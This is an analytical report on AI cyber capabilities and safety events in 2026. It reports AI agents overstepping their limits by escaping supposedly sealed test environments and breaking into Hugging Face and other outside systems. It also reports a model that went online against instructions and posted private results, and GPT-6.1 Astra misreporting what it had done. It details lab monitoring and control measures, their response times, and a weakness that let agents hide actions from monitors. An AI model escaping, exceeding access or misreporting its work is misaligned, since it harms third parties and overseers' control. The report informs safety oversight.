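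The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, provided the first independent evidence of a model finishing a long attack by itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. On separate expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

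The simulation leaves out much of what makes real attacks hard. The attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but could not say how the model would do against good defences. Many small organisations have no staff watching their networks, so the result matters to them despite these limits.

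In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, the improvement could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would give the newer one at least six of the nine total successes almost one time in five. A second simulation gives better evidence of progress. No model, including the earlier Mythos Preview, had completed it before the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

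OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's tests. OpenAI reports 2 of 10 for the same model, so its figure of 7 of 10 for the successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, may not be directly comparable with AISI's results. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that such abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, developers, including those that release their models' weights, cannot avoid these abilities simply by leaving hacking out of training.

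### How fast the test scores rise

AISI also measures a time horizon for cyber tasks, similar to METR's for software but at 80% reliability instead of 50%. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reports that its estimate of the horizon's doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, which raises the implied annual growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend.

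Dropping any single model leaves the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The tasks are a bigger problem, because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of them and relied on estimates for the rest, and only six take eight hours or longer. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released about six months earlier, reached 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

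AISI limited every model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep the results comparable. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them. The limit means that these tests understate what a well-funded user could do. However, most of the tests also lack the defences of a real target, which makes them easier, and nobody has measured how far the two errors cancel out.

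### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High but not Critical because, in tests on Chromium and Firefox, it did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. It did find bugs, and OpenAI says it produced the building blocks of an exploit. GPT-6 Astra did assemble a complete working attack by itself. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and on 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating, its first.

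Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8 into working exploits. V8 is the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and used two zero-days that the testers had not known about. In assessments led by human experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

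This is strong evidence that the model can attack well-protected software, but weaker evidence that it meets the threshold as written, which requires "many" critical systems. OpenAI described only one browser and one operating system besides V8. The company may have had more evidence than it published, or it may have chosen the higher rating to be safe. The choice was reasonable because it brought stricter controls on development. It was also good publicity for a company that sells security tools, so outside tests remain important.

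### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with extra training in security work, and rated it Critical as well. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that it scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit a specified flaw in a remote target. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, scored 32.1%.

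According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of its tasks against widely used business software such as GitLab and PostgreSQL, but found only 40.3% of flaws when it couldn't see a program's source code. An outsider attacking a company's private software usually can't see the source code either, whereas anyone can read the code of Firefox or Linux.

The model's results on those two programs are more informative than the benchmarks. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that engineers at Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. Mozilla had already searched the code with several generations of frontier models. It began shipping fixes for the new flaws, so someone other than OpenAI has confirmed the claim.

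The model helped write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers. CNA reports that 588 of these flaws were previously unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 166 exploits with the same research tool, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*. The exploits give full control of a machine to someone who already has an account on it, so an outside attacker would first need another way in.

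OpenAI also tested its models with Dragos, an industrial security company, on a simulated power plant. Starting with very little information, a model found two zero-day flaws in real engineering software that manages the settings of protective relays, the devices that cut the power when something goes wrong.

| Evidence | Who ran the test or made the claim | Target | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
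| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic | Real organisations | Little in public |
| Mythos Preview's 32-step attack | AISI | Simulated network without defenders | The test was independent |
| Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system | OpenAI | Real software under test conditions | Reports of two V8 flaws going to the maintainers |
| GPT-6 Cyber's benchmark scores | OpenAI | Test environments | None in the published figures |
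| GPT-6 Cyber's Firefox flaws | OpenAI | Real software | Mozilla rated them and began issuing fixes |
| GPT-6 Cyber's Linux exploits | OpenAI | Real software | Maintainers have received 304 critical findings |
| Zero-days in power-plant software | Dragos, with OpenAI's models | Real software on a mock plant | Dragos described the result |

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI also began testing whether models leave forbidden systems alone. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 99.93% of tests without safety instructions, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, and in every test with them. Clubic says OpenAI refused to explain what happened in the other 0.07%. At that rate, a customer running 10,000 similar tasks without the instructions could expect about seven violations, and even one could be serious if it reached another company's systems.

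### Who gets access

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public in April. It selected organisations that defend important software and gave them access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The company's reason, as Shah (2026) summarises it in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, was that the model was too powerful for general release.

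According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, began in May 2026. It has had two levels since August. Most security teams start with Daybreak Blue, which gives them OpenAI's general models without the separate filters that screen other users' security requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for tasks such as writing exploits to prove that a flaw is real. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) links the August expansion to defenders' complaints that frontier models often refused their requests.

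Removing the filters made little difference to the most sensitive requests, because the general models had also learned in training to refuse them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced security requests that each version completed in an internal test:

| Access | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| General public | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
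| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

For these tasks, the important distinction is between Blue and Red. Blue mostly spares defenders from interruptions in routine work such as reviewing code or investigating a break-in.

Both individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI says it controls access through identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal statements from the customer. On 1 September it began requiring individual members to log in with hardware security keys, small devices that prevent someone from logging in with a stolen password alone. According to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, organisations in Daybreak Red must use a central login system with a second proof of identity, and need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI first gave that model to a small group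 of Red customers and planned to extend it to the rest within weeks.

As with trusted access in biology, an approved customer may still have bad intentions. A legal statement deters an established security firm with a reputation to lose, but has little effect on a spy who has spent years building a cover. OpenAI therefore also watches for actions outside a customer's authorisation. This monitoring helps only if OpenAI knows what the authorisation covers, which may be hard to confirm when the target belongs to a third company that has no relationship with OpenAI.

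The public can use Astra, but OpenAI blocks its advanced security work. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden security requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures exclude the separate classifiers that provide a second barrier. OpenAI refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that seem risky. It warned that the checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

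### Shorter deadlines for fixing flaws

Researchers who find a flaw usually report it privately to the software's maintainers and publish it after a deadline. The deadline puts pressure on maintainers who might otherwise leave the flaw alone, and publication lets users protect themselves even if no fix exists. But publication also informs attackers, so a short deadline is dangerous if maintainers cannot keep up.

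On 16 November, Anthropic announced that it would cut this deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws found by its models. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the change applies to flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, and that other flaws will have a 45-day deadline. If maintainers don't respond, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Once a patch is available, it will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing the full technical details. The seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already using stays the same.

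Anthropic's reason is that the old deadlines assumed fixes would take as long as people need to make them, and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon. It says neither assumption still holds, because if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Waiting 90 days therefore leaves users exposed for longer without keeping the flaw secret.

Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days, is also shortening its deadline, but more slowly, from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. It disagrees with Anthropic about giving minor flaws longer because it believes a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. That is a fair point about discovery, but maintainers with limited time still need to know which flaws to fix first.

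The burden on maintainers could be large. Suppose a project can fix ten serious flaws a month and Anthropic reports thirty at once. The maintainers can just finish if they have 90 days before disclosure, but if they have only 30, twenty flaws become public before they are fixed. Anthropic promises guidance with each report, and a patch or temporary protection where possible. It will agree on a timetable with suppliers of hard-to-update software, such as that used in critical infrastructure. The policy excludes AI findings that no person has reviewed.

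Some maintainers already appear to be struggling to keep up. Alongside the new policy, Anthropic gave them another 30 days for serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day deadline. OpenAI's Linux results also show a backlog. By 5 November, OpenAI had working exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws and had sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. Even if all 304 findings were among those flaws, another 284 had not been sent, and OpenAI said it was working on them.

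Models can write patches as well as find flaws, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) made patching the programme's main aim in June. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, gave the idea some support in November when he wrote that fixes were coming in faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. But somebody who knows the software still has to check that a generated patch removes the flaw without breaking anything else, and users have to install it.

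### Does a head start make everyone safer?

OpenAI argues that it should put its best models "in the hands of trusted defenders everywhere" before attackers use AI at scale. This is better than releasing GPT-6 Cyber to everyone, which would give attackers the model on the same day as defenders. It is also better than withholding the model entirely, which would leave hundreds of flaws in Firefox and Linux for someone less careful to find.

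The argument still depends on defenders finishing the repairs. Take a program with 1,000 hidden flaws, of which defenders find 600 during their head start. Attackers then get a model that finds 300. The number they can use depends on how many repairs users have installed, and on whether the two models tend to find the same flaws:

| Flaws repaired and installed by then | Open to attackers if their model finds flaws at random | Open if it finds only flaws the defenders also found |
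|---|---|---|
| 600 | 120 | 0 |
| 200 | 240 | 200 |

If Anthropic is right that models increasingly find the same flaws, the right-hand column is more accurate. A head start then works very well when defenders repair everything they find, but much less well when they don't. Finding flaws without repairing them may even make matters worse, because someone could steal the list of flaws.

The benefits are therefore uneven. Firefox can update itself on millions of computers within days of a fix, so its users gain from the head start without doing anything. A factory that cannot stop its machines to update them gains much less, and may be worse off for a while after the patch comes out, because attackers can study it. Most small organisations probably have no one who could use Daybreak even if OpenAI approved them, so they depend on their suppliers.

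Figures on actual attacks are not yet conclusive. According to ITPro, Google's threat researchers found that the number of flaws disclosed each month had more than doubled since the start of 2026, and that the number exploited by attackers had risen similarly. Disclosures would be expected to rise if defenders were using the models well. The rise in exploited flaws suggests that attackers have not fallen behind, although better detection could explain part of it. Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the head start. In November, the same researchers found a server containing an attacker's AI system for researching flaws and developing ways to exploit them, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

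Attackers have other ways to get around restrictions. The spies in Anthropic's 2025 report used a model that the company sold openly, and OpenAI says that attempts to misuse its models are increasing. Some of these attempts come from groups that try to distil the models, which means training a rival model on their answers. Distillation could give a group some of a restricted model's abilities without the group stealing its weights.

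Open-weight models set the clearest limit on how long a head start can last. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on individual cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it has fewer simulations than individual tasks.

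CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, reached a similar result for GLM-5.2's general abilities, which it compared to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Just after GLM-5.2 came out, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned publicly that AI models were only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

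Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI calculated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did worse, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. The models' safeguards were hardly an obstacle, as in RAND's tests on biology.

If the lag stays the same, open models would match Mythos Preview's April abilities between August and November 2026, and GPT-6 Cyber's between March and June 2027. AISI warns against assuming the lag will hold, because its comparison covers closed models only up to February, before the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Open models might take longer to repeat that jump. But distillation and falling costs could shorten the wait, so a company planning its security cannot count on the longer estimate.

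With open models 4 to 7 months behind restricted ones, the disclosure deadline takes up much of the head start. If a restricted model finds a flaw on the day of its release and the maintainers finish the patch exactly on a 90-day deadline, users have roughly one to four months to install it before an open model can find the same flaw. A 30-day deadline would give them three to six months, provided the maintainers can meet it. A hospital that updates its systems every three months would be in time under the 30-day deadline but might not be under the 90-day one.

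## Breaches during testing, pauses and delays, July to December 2026

Restricting who can use a model does not control what it does inside the company that built it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems during a test, though no hacker or customer was directing them. Other developers then disclosed similar breaches, and by December both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused, delayed or withheld some of their work.

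### How the agents reached outside systems

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment it had meant to seal off from the outside world. Some of the models were versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards, and one was a more capable research model. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the models left the environment and broke into a Hugging Face database that included answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI has not named. OpenAI says the research model drove the attack. That model came out of training experiments that began in May and June, and the company never intended to release it.

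OpenAI had disclosed a separate failure the day before. A few employees had been using an unreleased model built for long tasks. OpenAI told the model to keep some test results private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. OpenAI says in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that its earlier tests had missed failures that appeared in this internal use. It suspended access, built new tests from these failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Such a model is useful because it keeps trying other approaches when one fails, but it may also try to work around safeguards.

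Anthropic then said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* describes a cybersecurity test in which Claude escaped a supposedly sealed environment and got into the systems of three real companies. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) lists Google and Meta among the developers whose models escaped test environments that summer. OpenAI also admitted that its agents had hacked an Australian government website.

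By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California sued the company in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that allegation, and neither number measures harm. But the count of more than 100 organisations comes from OpenAI itself, and it shows that the Hugging Face incident was not isolated.

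### Why the frameworks did not prevent this

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards throughout development only for Critical models. OpenAI first suspected a model of being Critical when it tested Astra in August, and it says Astra had no part in the Hugging Face breach. This requirement, the company's strictest for models in development, therefore did not yet apply to the models that caused the breach.

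Testing a model's hacking skills can itself create danger, though developers had treated testing as a way to reveal it. Testers remove the model's safeguards and give it tools, a target and a reason to persist. If containment fails, the public is exposed to a model with fewer restrictions than any that customers can buy. In Transformer, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this to an aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people on the ground.

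OpenAI also had a gap in its monitoring. It had concentrated on employees' use of frontier models and on frontier training runs that use reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. In August, it acknowledged that it had not monitored some of the other runs in which models used tools.

### What stopped in August

Right after the breach, OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately and let some resume under tighter controls. On 7 August, when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, it also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

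On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest run was on hold.

OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and flag anything suspicious for a slower, more thorough automated investigation. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the system finds a problem, which is a long time for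 software that can try thousands of actions. The monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the runs it covers, so OpenAI will have a continuing incentive to reduce it.

Anthropic announced its own pause on 31 August. It had halted external cyber evaluations, and for several weeks it had also stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. The pause covered the activity that had led to Claude's breaches, but not all of Anthropic's training.

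Over 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Some people in the industry saw the pauses as a result of the letter, according to a September article in Fortune (2026). The article described the two companies as competing to look more careful without losing customers. That competition can produce real precautions, but it favours those that outsiders notice, such as a two-week pause, over less visible ones, such as a year of work on network permissions.

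### The second escape and the model OpenAI withheld

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a research model exploited an error in the network settings to gain limited internet access and query a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. It was shorter than the August pause but covered more.

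OpenAI spent part of the pause having teams of agents attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these before it resumed training. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had fixed the error in February without realising it was a security problem. They had not released a new version, so users remained exposed until OpenAI reported it.

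OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or that its monitors would notice. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

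In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models in the pause. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, and more likely to press ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the interview and praises OpenAI for making its reasons public. Altman called the decision normal, because users would not have liked the model. An agent that misreports its work is a bad product, so the cancellation is weaker evidence that OpenAI would sacrifice commercial interests for safety. OpenAI kept the underlying model and hoped to train better versions from it.

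### OpenAI's rules for three stages

In November, OpenAI set out which protections it relies on at each stage of a model's life. Its general principle is to give a model more access as evidence of its good behaviour accumulates, and not to depend on any single protection working perfectly.

During research, OpenAI assumes that it cannot yet trust the model. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, behind several layers of isolation, and its strongest models attack those layers continuously. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the work automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also stop further output from research runs within 35 seconds of giving the instruction. This is much faster than the August procedure, but without an automatic stop, the time people take to notice a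 problem and decide to give the instruction still matters more than those 35 seconds.

Isolation offers less protection once employees start using a model for practical work. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, they can give it access to the wider internet, their workplace messages, and the company's code and internal systems. OpenAI therefore depends more on the model's own behaviour and on live monitoring, and watches especially for attempts to bypass security or send data where it should not go. It monitors all internal use that involves tools.

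At release, people outside OpenAI begin using the model, which can then reach computers that the company does not control. OpenAI has to judge whether the combined protections are adequate for the model's capabilities and the access users will give it. The company monitors most outside use, but not all. It has not published a pass mark for the safety reviews between stages.

In September, OpenAI issued its first guidelines for safety cases, covering technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. In a safety case, staff have to argue that continuing to train a model is safe, and weak evidence should count against them. Under a capability threshold, by contrast, training continues unless tests find that the model is too dangerous, so a weak test works in the company's favour. Safety cases are the better arrangement, provided that whoever reads them is willing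 to reject them. In November, four outside groups began assessing models in training and internal use, but OpenAI has not given them the power to stop a training run.

### Anthropic crosses its threshold for AI research

Anthropic made its main announcement that month in a prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling them shares. Zinner traced how one passage changed. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it said it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research. It based this on its overall pace and its expectations of future models, not on observations of current ones.

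In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. This is compatible with the November finding, which rests on the pace of progress and not on whether Mythos 5.2 could replace the company's researchers. The model did not seem close to doing so.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration below the threshold of a factor of 2. METR, which had read the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. The measurement is too rough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

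METR then worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports METR's estimate that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's use of AI probably accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. These figures match the threshold less closely than they appear to, because Anthropic also compares its pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would be 1.2. The ratio is then 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. At the top of METR's range, it is 3 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.1. This is a crude way to separate AI's contribution, but it suggests that Anthropic needed its forecasts to reach a firm conclusion.

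Using forecasts was the cautious choice because, by the time test scores show a faster trend, the research behind the new models is already finished and safeguards for it come too late. But outsiders cannot check the forecasts, because Anthropic withheld them to avoid helping its competitors. The declaration also triggers plans for more security and record-keeping, but it does not trigger a pause. On 10 November, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

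### The delay until January

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In it, he explained why the company was delaying pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said Anthropic wanted to protect its model weights better and improve alignment. He was willing to delay longer if the safeguards were not ready by January.

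Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is using the delay to move more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security work. It has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using it to make later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety research during the wait.

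Some news reports, including CyberScoop's, described the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. Amodei's essay covers release delays separately. Anthropic had paused the general release of some new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough, and it had limited employees' use of another model while it improved monitoring. These measures affect models that already exist, so they reduce risk sooner than delaying a model that has not been trained.

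Tech Trenches doubts that the announcement was news, because Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had postponed pre-training by more than a month. Only Anthropic knows the original date or will see the new one, and it decides which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. Tech Trenches still accepts that a delay probably took place, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

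### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that every developer be required to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI complained that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

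It proposes basing the thresholds largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). For each of N tokens, the testers record the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that came next. The log-perplexity is L = −(1/N) × Σ ln *p*, and the perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

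OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores on 22 November. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports the log-perplexities below. The second column converts them, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 and productive step-by-step reasoning |
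| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | New abilities that OpenAI expects but cannot name |

The last row is the best argument for the proposal. Each existing threshold describes a particular harm, so developers can test only for dangers they have already thought of. A limit on perplexity would make them stop and check before a model develops abilities that nobody is testing for. Pachocki concedes that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would emerge at each level.

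Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a shared standard. The score depends on the text used and on how a company divides it into tokens, so different laboratories' scores are hard to compare. OpenAI calculated its own scores on its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity also misses improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra but kept its underlying model, which suggests that later training can change a model's behaviour a great deal without improving its text prediction. OpenAI would therefore use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

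For the first threshold, OpenAI would require progress on monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, and after the events of the summer monitorability is a sensible place to start. But the company has not named a number for the first limit, a date or a body to enforce it, so the proposal does not yet restrict anyone. Amodei, who wants similar thresholds, asked for legislation to impose them.

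### How much the voluntary pauses count for

The pauses and delays differed widely in what they covered and how long they lasted.

| Period in 2026 | Company | What stopped | What came before it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Hugging Face breach, early results for Astra | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Not stated |
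| August | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations, riskier training environments | Claude's breaches during evaluations | Several weeks for the training |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model reaching the internet | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Permanent for this version |
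| From November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

Supporters of voluntary restraint can point out that developers have accepted losses and fixed weaknesses. OpenAI gave up a finished model and found ways out of its research systems before another agent used them. Some decisions followed test results rather than breaches, including the limits on Astra and the cancellation of GPT-6.1. Amodei says Anthropic also withheld Mythos from February to June and probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. That delay came before the summer's incidents and was longer than any in the table.

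Critics are right that most of the measures to contain models during development came only after agents had reached other people's systems. The pauses were also short given how fast models improve. If models' time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 6% in 11 days and 27% in six weeks. The pauses held back less progress than that, because other research continued. A short pause can still be worthwhile if the company knows what it has to repair, as OpenAI mostly did in September. It is much less useful for an open problem such as alignment, because nobody can say whether six weeks will be enough.

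The most serious weakness is that the companies judge themselves, and OpenAI provides the clearest evidence. In August it decided that its research systems were safe enough to restart its largest run, and within a month a model had got out again. OpenAI's monitoring and response may well have kept the second incident small. But an independent reviewer with authority over the restart might have insisted that the new defences face, in August, the kind of attack that exposed many holes in them in September.

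The pauses are therefore good evidence that these companies will stop briefly to repair a known fault and will withhold a model that behaves badly. They provide little evidence about whether the companies would stop for long while a rival catches up, which is the case that worries people most. Amodei wrote, "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution." Mowshowitz calls this line conclusive in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. In January, Anthropic itself will decide whether its safeguards are good enough to begin training.

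## Jobs: what has been measured, 2025 to 2026

The pauses of 2026 delayed new models, but firms kept using existing ones. In May 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise US unemployment from about 4% to between 10% and 20%. By late 2026, economists had found fewer young people working in the office jobs most exposed to AI, but no general loss of jobs. They disagreed about how much of the decline among young workers was due to AI.

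### What people give to Claude

Anthropic's main instrument is its Economic Index, a series of reports that began in early 2025. Anthropic has Claude sort a sample of anonymised conversations by task and match the tasks to occupations. It also labels how people work with Claude. In "automation", a user hands over a task, such as a translation, with little or no further input. In "augmentation", the user and Claude work through the task together.

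The split between automation and augmentation depends heavily on the product. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through its API, which lets firms build Claude into their own software, involved automation. On Claude.ai, its chat service, the figure was about 50%. By February 2026, augmentation accounted for 53% of Claude.ai conversations, up from 52% in November, according to PPC Land. Coding was still the most common use, at 35%. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of traffic in three months as people used Claude for a wider range of tasks.

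The latest edition as of mid-November came out in June 2026. Anthropic (2026) classified what people take away from their conversations. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. It also compared Anthropic's chat products with Claude Code, which can work for long periods by itself. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat but one human prompt in Claude Code. A writer who switches from chat to Claude Code can therefore move from augmentation to automation while doing the same job.

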